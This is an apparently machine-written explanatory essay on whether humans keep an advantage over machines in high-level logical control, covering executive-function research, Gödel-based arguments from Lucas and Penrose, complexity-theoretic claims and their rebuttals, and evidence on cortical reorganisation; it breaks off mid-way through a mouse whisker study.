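# Do humans keep an advantage over machines in high-level logical control?

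## What high-level logical control is, and what an advantage in it would be

High-level logical control is the top layer of thinking: choosing goals and rules, holding to them, noticing when they stop working, changing them, and checking one's own reasoning. Psychologists study much of it under the name of executive functions. Scientists and journalists often say people will stay ahead of machines in this area, commonly arguing that the brain can reorganise itself and a computer cannot. Whether that claim holds may depend on what is meant by "control", "machine" and "ahead", each of which has several meanings.

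A bookkeeper's work at the end of the month illustrates the parts of high-level logical control. Her ledger is out by £90, and her goal is to find the mistake. Holding that goal means returning to the search after each interruption and not simply entering a £90 adjustment to make the columns agree. Her firm now enters refunds as negative sales, but for ten years she entered them as costs, so booking a refund correctly means applying a rule against a habit. Because 90 is divisible by nine, she suspects that someone swapped two digits (450 for 540, say). When she finds no such error, she looks for a missing invoice instead, which is a shift of rule. She plans by running the quick checks before the slow ones and copying the ledger before correcting anything. When a missing £90 invoice turns up, she checks her own reasoning by asking whether two other errors might be cancelling each other out.

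An observer can score all of this from the bookkeeper's behavior: whether she kept to her goal through the interruptions, how often she slipped back into the old way with refunds, how long she kept looking for swapped digits after finding none, whether an early step blocked a later one, and how many of her own mistakes she caught before anyone else did. The same measures work for a machine. Choosing the goal is harder to score. The bookkeeper's employer set hers, and most tests of people and machines include the goal in the instructions.

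### Executive functions

*Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Friedman and Miyake, 2016) defines executive functions as high-level processes that control lower-level ones to support goal-directed behaviour. The standard division into updating, shifting and inhibition goes back to *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Miyake, Friedman and colleagues, 2000), which reported an experiment on all three. Updating means replacing old items in working memory, the few things a person has in mind at one moment, with newer and more relevant ones. Shifting means moving between tasks or rules. Inhibition means deliberately suppressing a dominant or automatic response.

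In the experiment, 137 students did nine simple tasks, three for each function. In one shifting task, they added three to every number on one list, subtracted three from every number on a second, and alternated between adding and subtracting on a third. The extra time the third list took was the measure of shifting. In an updating task, they saw fifteen words one at a time and then wrote down the latest word in each of several categories, such as metals or relatives. One of the inhibition tasks was the Stroop task, in which they named the colour of the ink when the word spelled a different colour.

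Miyake and colleagues used three tasks for each function because no single task measures only one ability. The Stroop task, for example, also depends on colour vision, and they had to leave out one volunteer who was colour-blind. Statistically extracting what the three tasks had in common gave a cleaner measure of each function. On that measure, the functions were moderately correlated and clearly separable. A student who was good at one tended to be good at the others, with plenty of exceptions.

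The students also took five common but more complex psychological tests. Scores on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning, correlated mostly with shifting. Scores on the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle often considered a test of planning, correlated with inhibition. Performance on two tasks at once correlated with none of the three abilities. So even in people, a test's reputation is a poor guide to what it measures. It is harder still to know what a test measures in a machine, because these correlations come from people, and a program that shifts between rules well may not be able to follow a rule that goes against habit.

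The three functions do not cover all of high-level logical control. They leave out checking an argument for errors, as well as planning, which Miyake and colleagues set aside as a higher-level ability that is harder to define precisely. Other definitions are wider. *Explaining Children's Life Outcomes* includes forming goals, and treats reasoning and problem solving as higher-order functions that emerge from the basic ones. The number of basic functions is also uncertain. *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, a systematic review that shares its main title with the original experiment, covered 46 samples and 9,756 people and found that the model researchers most often accepted varied with age. The three-part account is best treated as a useful vocabulary, not as a description of three separate parts of the brain.

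People usually associate high-level control with the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. Center for BrainHealth's *Brain Health in the Age of AI* (2026), a white paper from the University of Texas at Dallas, calls it the region most responsible for planning, reasoning and inhibitory control. The association began with patients such as Phineas Gage, the nineteenth-century railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the front of his skull. People with damage there often cannot regulate their behaviour, even when they do well on IQ tests. How the region exerts control is still a matter of theory. The neuroscientist Earl Miller, interviewed in Isaacs-Thomas's *How Does the Brain Control Itself?* (2026), proposes that brain waves recruit and coordinate the neurons that a given thought requires. But Miyake and colleagues warn against treating "frontal" and "executive"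 as synonyms, because some patients with frontal damage pass tests of executive function and some with damage elsewhere fail them badly. Executive functions are defined by what they do, so the lack of a prefrontal cortex does not by itself show how well a machine keeps to a rule.

### What a language model is

The machines in the current debate are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Each consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with a text. As Psychiatric Times' *The Human Brain vs the Chatbot Brain* (2026) describes it, each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the results and a constant, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. In training, an algorithm compares the network's prediction with the right answer and works backwards through the layers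 to find how each weight should change. Training is separate from use, during which the weights usually stay fixed.

The context, which is the text and other input the model works from, does change during use. The model calculates which fragment of text is likely to come next, the surrounding program adds a fragment to the context, and the calculation runs again, so the model's output becomes part of its input. Many recent models produce a long stretch of reasoning text before they answer. If that text includes a statement that the colour rule has stopped working, the statement affects everything the model generates afterwards, even though the weights have not changed.

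A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and passes on its actions. If a language model did the bookkeeper's job, the harness would open the ledger, run the searches and return the results as new context. A harness can also feed the model's output back to it as new input and keep the process going for hours. This complicates the contrast Miller draws in his interview with Isaacs-Thomas between a brain with a constant inner narrative and an AI that merely responds to inputs, though his description of the AI is fair for a bare model. In practice, the machine being compared with people is a model with a harness and a spending limit.

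### What an advantage has to specify

The claim that people are ahead of machines means little unless it specifies the tasks, the people, how much time and money they had, and the date. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test, and that group is always narrower than "humans". The volunteers in Miyake and colleagues' experiment were undergraduates at one American university who took part for course credit, so they are a reasonable baseline for students but a doubtful one for air-traffic controllers. A claim about human superiority might concern the average adult, the trained expert or the best person alive, and it can be true of the best person but false of the average adult.

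Time and money work the same way. A machine may answer in seconds and gain little from another hour, while a person may need that hour. With a larger budget, a firm can run a model a hundred times and keep the best attempt, or hire a second bookkeeper. Suppose one machine and two groups of people attempt the same 100 puzzles, and the rule in each puzzle changes partway through. All the figures below are invented.

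| People compared | Time per puzzle | People's score | Machine's score | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average adults | 5 minutes | 40 | 60 | Machine |
| Average adults | 2 hours | 70 | 65 | People |
| Trained experts | 5 minutes | 75 | 60 | People |
| Trained experts | 2 hours | 90 | 65 | People |

The machine beats average adults when both have five minutes but loses to them when both have two hours, because the extra time adds thirty points to the adults' score and only five to the machine's. Experts beat the machine even at five minutes. If a successor machine scored 80 in two hours, it would beat the average adults but not the experts, and two newspapers could accurately report that result under opposite headlines. The capability boundary is the line between what people do better and what machines do better at a given date, on stated tasks and terms, so each set of terms has its own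 boundary.

### How strong is the claim?

Public claims about the human advantage vary in strength, and speakers often shift between stronger and weaker ones. The strongest is that no machine could ever match people. Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist known for linking the brains of monkeys to robotic limbs, takes this position in The Mind of the Universe's *Miguel Nicolelis*, an interview from about 2016. Asked whether digital machines can emulate human behaviour, he answers "not a chance, not ever". He and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue the case at length in a monograph. According to Nicolelis Lab's summary, they set out to refute the possibility that any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, will ever simulate the brain's capacities.

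A claim that machines will never do something needs an argument from principle, because no number of failed machines could prove it and one working machine would refute it. Its defenders also need to say what the machine would have to do. A program might outperform people at keeping and changing rules without simulating a brain, so humans could lose their advantage in control even if no machine ever simulates one.

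A more limited claim is that machines built in the current way cannot do it. Roberts (2026), in *Brain science set to shape the future of AI*, attributes a view of this kind to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that chatbot-style systems will not lead to true intelligence. A success by a machine of the current design would refute this, but only if someone had defined that design beforehand, including whether it covers reasoning text or a harness with a memory. Otherwise, every success could be credited to a new kind of machine, and the claim would be impossible to refute. "True intelligence" would also need to be replaced beforehand with a list of tasks.

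The weakest claim, and the easiest to check, is that machines do not match humans at high-level logical control today. An interviewee in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *What I think is going to be more difficult* comes close to this claim, saying "Certainly not at the moment". A fair comparison between the best available systems and a stated group of people can refute or support such a claim, but only for the date of the comparison. Failures of an older model are not evidence about a newer one. If people lost the comparison today, the result would not bear on a claim about what the best human experts can do with more time, unless the test had included them.

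All three strengths can appear in one statement. According to the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato, Nicolelis said of intelligence that no machine does this and none ever will, then added that he meant at least the digital machines we know. That qualification withdraws much of the "ever". In the same passage he describes intelligence as a property that emerges from organic matter. On that definition no test result could count against his claim, but the claim also doesn't tell us whether a machine can find the error in a ledger. *Here's why we'll never be able to build a brain*, an article by the psychologist and neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, is likewise more cautious than its title. She writes that today's computers lack anything like a body to regulate, but allows that engineers may yet come up with one.

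### The argument from the brain that reshapes itself

The popular argument for a lasting advantage appears in a mild form in The Educator's *Study reveals the brain advantages that AI still can't match*. There Ken Purnell, an educational neuroscientist at CQUniversity in Australia, locates the real power of the human brain in its ability to "adapt, learn from experience and continually reshape itself". Nicolelis, in his interview with The Mind of the Universe, draws the stronger conclusion that this adaptation puts the brain beyond the reach of any digital machine that needs code to run. Written out in full, the argument that people will keep the upper hand has four premises:

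1. The brain reorganises itself.
2. This reorganisation is what produces high-level logical control.
3. Machines have no equivalent.
4. Machines will not acquire one.

Few people dispute that the brain changes with experience, but "reorganises" can mean either plasticity, in which experience changes the strength of connections, or cortical reorganisation, in which an area of the brain takes on a function it did not have before. Neuroscientists disagree about cortical reorganisation. A speaker who has evidence for plasticity may go on to draw conclusions that depend on cortical reorganisation.

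The argument depends most on the link from reorganisation to control, which usually gets the least support. The Center for BrainHealth comes close to stating this link when it says that grappling with challenges strengthens the circuits required for complex thought. As evidence it cites a 7.9% rise in blood flow across the brain after a course of cognitive training. But a rise in blood flow does not measure new wiring, much less show that new wiring produces control. Nicolelis says that the dynamic properties his laboratory found in rats and monkeys were the same in humans. If a rat's brain is plastic too, plasticity alone cannot explain what people can do and rats cannot. It might be necessary for human control but far from sufficient. Even if brains need it, a machine might produce the same behaviour in another way.

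Whether machines have an equivalent depends on whether the word refers to a mechanism or to a result. Barrett contrasts the static parts of a computer with a brain that constantly rewires itself, and as a description of mechanism this fits a language model whose weights stay fixed in use. But the bookkeeper's employer cares about the result, which is whether the search changes direction when the evidence does, and a change of context might be enough for that. A Psychiatric Times article by a psychiatrist and a physics student fully accepts the difference in mechanism, describing a brain that continually programs itself and a chatbot that learns in separate training phases. Yet it reaches the opposite forecast, that machines may pass a barrier which the human brain cannot.

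The argument also depends on the prediction that machines will not acquire an equivalent. Without that prediction, it shows at most that humans have an advantage for now. Nothing about present brains or machines establishes the prediction. In The Mind of the Universe, Nicolelis gives a separate reason for it: technology is a projection of the mind, and no product of a biological system can be more complex than the system that created it. If that principle were sound and sufficient, it would settle the question without any appeal to plasticity. But it is probably not sufficient, because a machine can be less complex than a person and still do a particular job better, as a pocket calculator does with arithmetic.

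## Arguments that machines could never match human reasoning, and the replies

An argument from principle that no machine could ever match human reasoning would, if correct, settle the question without any testing. The best-known attempt comes from mathematical logic, and a more recent one comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem. People also cite Yann LeCun and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as support for the claim that machines could never match people, but each was criticising a particular kind of machine.

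### The Gödel argument

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, stated so exactly that a machine could check any proof. The system is consistent if its rules never lead to both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some true statements about numbers cannot be proved in it.

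Gödel coded the formulas of a formal system S as numbers, which let him build a statement of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when G has no proof in S. If S proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. That would contradict G, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it contains no proof of G, which means that G is true but unprovable in S.

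Thirty years later an Oxford philosopher, Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied the theorem to minds. His argument has five steps:

1. A machine has a definite number of basic operations and built-in assumptions.
2. Someone could therefore write it down as a formal system, whose theorems are the statements the machine produces as true.
3. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, its system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
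4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

The obvious reply is to give the machine the missing sentence as a new axiom. Lucas points out that this makes a different machine, with a new Gödel sentence. Adding a device that endlessly generates Gödel sentences does not help either. The device follows a finite rule, so the enlarged machine is still a formal system, and a person can construct a Gödel sentence for it too. In a later retrospective, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) calls his argument a schema for refuting each proposed machine in turn, and says he never offered a simple proof that minds are better than machines.

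Alan Turing considered this type of objection a decade before Lucas. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replied that people give wrong answers too, and that nobody had proved the human intellect free of similar limits. He added that someone who exposes one machine's error wins only a "petty triumph" over that machine, and other machines might answer the question correctly. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior. In his view, anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must be able to specify one machine that does everything a mind does, and even one trivial failure rules that machine out.

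This rejoinder makes the argument harder to refute, but much less useful as evidence for a human advantage in control. Lucas accepts that engineers could build a machine to simulate any one piece of mind-like behaviour, and even to outdo people at it. He denies only that a single machine could simulate every piece. A bookkeeper looking for a missing £90 doesn't need to assert a machine's Gödel sentence. So even if Lucas is right, a machine might keep to its goals, drop failed rules and check its own work better than any person does.

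### Knowing that the system is consistent

Most critics dispute the step at which a person sees that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* S is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. As the logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, ordinary arithmetic is enough to prove that G is equivalent to the consistency of S. To outdo the machine, a person has to assert G outright, which requires knowing that S is consistent.

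Suppose someone gives a logician a thousand pages of axioms and rules and claims that they describe how the logician reasons about numbers. The logician may manage to write down the system's Gödel sentence, but this does not show that the sentence is true, because its truth depends on whether the system is consistent. The logician cannot count on proving consistency from within the system, because Gödel's second theorem rules this out for any consistent system of the relevant kind. If the pages do describe the logician's reasoning, the logician and the machine are in the same position. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam put this objection to Lucas even before Lucas's 1961 paper, and many others have made it since.

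Lucas answers that people can argue for their own consistency informally, without a proof inside any system, and that they have to assume it in order to think at all. He also cites Gerhard Gentzen's proof that elementary arithmetic is consistent, which relies on methods from outside elementary arithmetic. But as Lucas notes, those methods have to be consistent too. People may also be inconsistent even if they have to assume that they are consistent.

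Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove its own Gödel sentence and pass Lucas's test. Lucas replies that human contradictions are mistakes, comparable to a machine's occasional malfunctions. People withdraw them when they notice them, and do not use them to infer whatever they like. This is a fair description of ordinary reasoning, but it does not exclude a contradiction that nobody has noticed. Lucas himself gives the example of naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking and turned out to be inconsistent. Also, in some logics a contradiction does not imply every other statement, so a machine that used one of them could contain a contradiction without asserting nonsense.

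Lucas replies that a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. This matters for high-level logical control, which includes noticing and withdrawing errors. His claim is true of a machine that works by a fixed rule for listing statements it will never retract. It is much less clear for a program that may later retract what it asserts, because the theorem in its usual form applies to a fixed list of theorems. Language models sometimes contradict themselves, so they do not produce a consistent list, and the theorem does not prevent one from stating any particular truth. Lucas could say that such a machine is too erratic to be a model of the mind, but his case would then depend on how consistent people are, which is a question for psychologists.

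The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty in 1967. Constructing a Gödel sentence for a system requires understanding the system in detail, and a system that captured human mathematical ability might be too complex for any human to understand. On this view, Lucas has shown only that either no formal system captures what people can do in arithmetic, or one does and people cannot understand its specification. Lucas replies that other mathematicians, and computers, could help. They might well help him write the sentence down, but he would still need to know that the system was consistent.

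### Penrose's two versions

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His earlier version is close to Lucas's but uses a theorem of Turing's about computations that never stop. Suppose mathematicians rely on a procedure, A, that halts only when it has established that a given computation will run for ever. Turing's method yields a computation, C, that does exactly what A does when A is run on C. If A halted, C would halt too, and A's result would be wrong. So if A is sound, meaning that its results are never wrong, A does not halt on C, and C runs for ever. A person who knows that A is sound can work this out, though A cannot establish it.

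Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find mathematical truths. The word "knowably" means that his conclusion does not rule out their using a sound algorithm that nobody can know to be sound.

Penrose's 1994 book also contains a newer argument. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) describes it as much more interesting than the other. Penrose (1996) restates it in a reply to critics as the reasoning of an idealised mathematician. Suppose a system F contains all my methods of proof. My methods are sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F". The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and F′ should contain everything I can derive from that supposition. I therefore cannot be F, and the same reasoning rules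 out any other system. In this version, the mathematician does not have to discover which system might describe human reasoning or check that system for contradictions.

The argument requires the mathematician to know that human methods of proof are sound. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers sees this assumption as the argument's greatest vulnerability and tries to show that it leads to a contradiction by itself. Penrose responds by restricting the argument to statements that a particular computation never stops, and says the contradiction does not arise for these. He adds that the whole point of a proof is to produce belief, so mathematicians must trust their methods. But people can trust a method that is unsound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott points to the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring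 regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that was accepted until Percy Heawood refuted the proof in 1890.

Penrose considers such errors irrelevant because mathematicians can correct them. His argument concerns what people can perceive in principle through mathematical understanding, and he accepts that individuals, and even the whole mathematical community, may fall well short of that ideal. This concession limits what the argument can show about people and machines, because a machine could match all actual people, who have limited time and make mistakes, without matching the ideal.

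Feferman agrees with Penrose that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but says the Gödelian argument does nothing to strengthen his conviction. He thinks mathematicians find proofs through a mixture of heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration that has no general rules. He lists a series of logical errors in Penrose's 1994 book, most of which Penrose accepts, though Feferman does not think these errors alone defeat the argument. He contrasts the argument with Gödel's more cautious statement of 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable. Gödel's theorem leaves both possibilities open.

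Penrose lists three ways to escape his conclusion. People might follow an algorithm they cannot know, their mathematical understanding might be unsound, or they might know the algorithm without recognising its role. He grants that all three are logically possible but asks whether they are plausible. He finds it hard to see how natural selection could have produced an algorithm for advanced mathematics when our remote ancestors had no use for it. The puzzle is reasonable, but a general ability to learn could solve it, and Penrose'sara­gument about natural selection doesn't show that such an ability must go beyond computation. An argument about plausibility is also much weaker than a proof that no machine could match human mathematical understanding.

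### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A newer argument is that matching human cognition is impossible in practice. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. An intractable problem may have a solution, but the time needed to find it grows so quickly with the problem's size that no realistic computer could handle large cases. They conclude that any AI systems created in the short run are "at best decoys".

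They call the problem AI-by-Learning, and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, quotes their definition. An engineer can draw examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation, s, with a behaviour. The engineer must find a program, A, no longer than a set limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

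Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s, and n measures the size of the situation. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that by the margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The engineer's method can sometimes fail, as long as its chance of finding a suitable program stays above a similar minimum. Van Rooij and colleagues chose these lenient terms so that the real task could only be harder.

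Their proof is a reduction, showing that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. Each sample in that problem is a string of n zeros and ones plus one more digit. The task is to determine whether some short, fast program predicts the digit perfectly from the string or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

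Suppose someone has a fast learner for AI-by-Learning. They give it the samples, with the string as the "situation" and the digit as the "behaviour", and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If a perfect predictor exists, the learner has a fair chance of finding a program that beats 50% by a detectable margin, and repeated runs improve that chance. If no good predictor exists, no program the learner returns can pass the test. The test can therefore tell the two cases apart, which solves Perfect-vs-Chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems for which nobody has found one in decades. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist. If they are right, there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning either.

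Guerzhoy objects to how van Rooij and colleagues use the distribution D. They introduce it as a description of human behaviour in various situations, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A learner might do well on human behaviour and fail on the artificial strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction does not work. He argues that the proof shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists have known in essence since the 1980s.

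He also shows that the same proof would rule out things machines already do. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, the same mathematics implies that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which machines have done since 2012. The proof would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs of the world have a structure that random pixels lack. One defence of the theorem is that D is not wholly arbitrary in the proof either, because a computer must be able to sample it quickly. Guerzhoy finds this restriction much too weak because it still allows behaviour generated by a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to scramble its input beyond recovery. Nobody has shown that human behaviour contains patterns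 like that.

Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including ones whose results are very hard to predict. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is limited, so people use pen and paper for complicated procedures. If the training data include the intermediate steps, the learning problem may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, nobody could learn to predict the result, but this would not be an interesting limit on machines.

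Learning systems also have built-in assumptions about which patterns are likely. For example, the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suited natural images. In Neerlandistiek's (2024) report on a talk by Iris van Rooij, the theorem is that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". It is an open question whether the right assumptions exist for human behaviour and whether anyone will find them. Guerzhoy says explicitly that he has not proved human behaviour to be learnable.

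Even a repaired proof would apply only to machines that learn from records of what people do. A program can also learn by trial and error, using a score that measures its success.

### Dreyfus and LeCun on particular designs

Hubert Dreyfus began criticizing AI in the 1960s and set out his argument at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). His target was symbolic AI, the dominant approach of the time, in which programmers wrote down facts about the world and explicit rules for reasoning about them. Dreyfus argued that beginners at chess or driving follow rules, but with experience they come to see what a situation calls for without consulting any. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described five stages of skill, from novice to expert, in which people rely less and less on explicit rules.

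Dreyfus also had a logical argument. A rule applies only in the right circumstances, so a program needs a way to recognise them. If it uses another rule to do this, that rule also applies only in the right circumstances, and so on without end. People escape the regress, he thought, because they have bodies, needs and a familiar world that make some things stand out as relevant. A bookkeeper with ten years' experience may feel that a figure looks wrong before she can say why. For high-level logical control, his argument has most force for noticing that a rule has stopped working, and less for following an explicit rule against a habit, which on his account is closer to what novices do.

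Turing had already distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can knowingly obey, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, which describe what a body does whether or not its owner knows them. This distinction limits such an argument, because an expert may follow no rules of conduct and still have a brain that obeys laws of behaviour, which a machine could in principle obey too.

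Neural networks gave the distinction practical importance. A language model learns to recognise a sarcastic remark or a suspicious invoice through training, without anyone writing the rules, and its skill may be as hard to put into rules as an expert's. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus no longer objected that networks depended on explicit rules. He asked instead whether a network without a human body and human needs would generalise from examples as people do. That is a serious empirical question, which his original argument does not answer.

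LeCun says that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, but he expects machines to reach it another way, so his view does not support the claim that humans will always stay ahead. He has proposed systems that learn an internal model of the physical world, largely from video and other sensory data, and use it to predict the results of possible actions before choosing one.

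One of LeCun's arguments bearing directly on control is that a language model's errors accumulate over a long answer. If each fragment of text the model generates has a 1% chance of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of 100 fragments has a 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, chance of staying on course. For 1,000 fragments, the chance is less than one in 20,000. On these assumptions, long chains of reasoning are almost certain to fail.

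The weak point in LeCun's argument is the word "irrecoverably", because the calculation assumes that every error is independent and permanent. If a model can detect a false step, write that it was false and go back, errors do not have to accumulate in this way. Researchers can measure how often models do this and on what kinds of task. The argument therefore depends on how well the machine can correct itself, which is one of the abilities in dispute.

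### The argument from physical computability

People who reject the claim that machines could never match human reasoning also argue from principle. The brain is a physical system. If a computer can calculate what physical laws imply for such a system as accurately as necessary, then a large enough computer could reproduce what the brain does, including how it chooses goals and changes rules. It would only have to behave as some competent person might, not predict what a particular brain will do. People sometimes object that a simulation is not the real thing, since a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. But observers judge control by behaviour, and a simulated bookkeeper could really find a missing invoice.

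Penrose believes that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein structures inside cells, and that the physics involved goes beyond what any computer can calculate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy records several objections, including Stanley Klein's point that the brain is too warm for quantum effects to be easy to find in its activity. Even if Penrose is right, his view counts only against computers. An artificial device that used the same physics could presumably do what a brain does. Lucas accepts that engineers might one day build something so complex that it has a mind of its own, but says that it would then no longer count as a machine. By that definition, no machine could ever match a mind, but people could still lose their lead to something engineers had built.

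Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a translation of a 2018 paper, sees no physical law against an ordinary device that does as much calculation as the brain. The thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit of information is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Switching a component in a modern computer takes about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, a few thousand times as much, so there is considerable room for improvement. Takahashi estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. This estimate is rough, since nobody agrees on what counts as one calculation in a brain, but it is far enough above the minimum to support his conclusion. He adds that going far beyond human performance on conventional digital computers would take a large amount of energy.

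The argument from physics establishes that a machine could match human reasoning, but very little about how to build one. Takahashi says that on a materialist view nothing forbids a machine with human cognitive abilities, but that nobody has verified what further technology it would need or how much the research would cost. Scientists had also not settled how much human versatility depends on having a body and learning from the surroundings. If it depends on them heavily, a perfect copy of the brain's wiring might still need a period of learning like a childhood. He also considers a less direct route, in which people fail to design a machine with human-like abilities but design one that can improve its own structure. Nobody knows how to do that either, or how much it would cost. Someone could accept the argument and still expect firms to keep employing bookkeepers for a century, because a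 machine that reproduced everything a bookkeeper's brain does might cost far more than her salary.

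## Checking the premise that the brain reorganises itself

Besides plasticity and cortical reorganisation, "reorganise" can describe recombination, in which the brain might handle a changed task by combining existing patterns of activity in a new way. If the bookkeeper went blind and learned braille, neuroscientists might look for a brain area taking over a new function. Learning her firm's new rule for refunds would change the strength of connections between neurons. Switching from looking for swapped digits to looking for a missing invoice takes her only a moment, and might need only a new combination of things she can already do.

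The popular argument for a lasting human advantage needs one of these processes both to exist and to produce high-level logical control.

### Can a brain area take over a new function?

Neuroscientists map the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, by recording what each spot responds to, such as a touch on one finger. In 1991 Tim Pons and colleagues reported a large change in the maps of macaques that had lost all feeling in one arm more than twelve years earlier. The area that normally responds to the hand responded to touches on the face, which is next to the hand on the map. Herta Flor and colleagues later described a similar shift in people who had lost an arm, and those with the largest shifts tended to have the worst phantom pain. The new maps therefore seemed to affect what people felt.

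More evidence came from studies of blind people, whose visual cortex became active when they read braille. Disrupting it with magnetic pulses doubled their reading errors. Some researchers concluded that areas of the human cortex are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that each could take on any of a wide range of unrelated functions.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, review many of the classic studies and conclude that reorganisation of this kind does not exist. They accept that patients recover abilities and that maps change. But they say that a changed map is not enough, and set three criteria for reorganisation:

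1. The area receives a new input or, if it controls movement, produces a new output.
2. It performs a computation that the same area does not perform in a normal animal.
3. Both changes matter for behaviour.

One reason for their doubt is the way researchers draw the maps. Suppose a patch of cortex responds to the hand with a strength of 10 and to the face with a strength of 4 (both figures are invented). A map that labels each patch by its strongest input shows this one as "hand". If signals from the hand stop, the map will show the patch as "face", even though its response to the face is still 4. The label has changed, but the patch has gained no new input or function.

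Makin and Krakauer find this problem in a textbook case. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months, and afterwards nearly all the cells they recorded in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. In normal kittens most of these cells already respond to both eyes, so the open eye's existing input became stronger. This is ordinary plasticity, though many accounts describe it as the open eye taking over the closed eye's territory. The same treatment had much less effect on adult cats.

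### The ferrets and the whiskers

The most striking evidence for reorganisation comes from ferrets. On the animals' first day of life, researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eye to a part of the brain that normally relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, patches of their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does. The connections within the auditory cortex had also come to resemble those in the visual cortex, although the researchers had not operated on the cortex itself.

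In a follow-up study, researchers trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. Destroying the normal visual route on the rewired side barely affected how well the ferrets detected lights. The rewired auditory cortex was processing visual input, because destroying it left the ferrets unable to detect lights reliably, though they still detected sounds.

By Makin and Krakauer's criteria, the auditory cortex had a new input, though only because surgeons had supplied it. It also seemed to perform a new computation, responding to angled lines. They consider the third criterion unmet, because a ferret can detect a light without knowing the angle of a line. On their reading, the auditory cortex used a general ability to detect signals, and only the source of the signals was new. The ferret researchers had themselves suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar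 operations on whatever input they receive.

This verdict is a little harsh, because the third criterion is better described as untested than as failed. The follow-up study, which Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur published in 2000, also reported that ferrets could use the rewired route to tell finer stripes from coarser ones, though less sharply than through the normal route. That is more than detecting a light, but it doesn't test whether the animals used the response to angled lines. In any case, no ferret's brain would have rewired itself in this way without surgery.

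The mouse whisker cortex is a simpler case and provides clearer evidence against reorganisation. Each whisker has its own small cluster of cells, called a barrel, which receives most of its input from that whisker. Researchers destroyed the barrel of one whisker, C1, with a light-triggered stroke. If neighbouring barrels could take over its function, some of their cells should have switched from responding mainly to their own whiskers to responding to C1.

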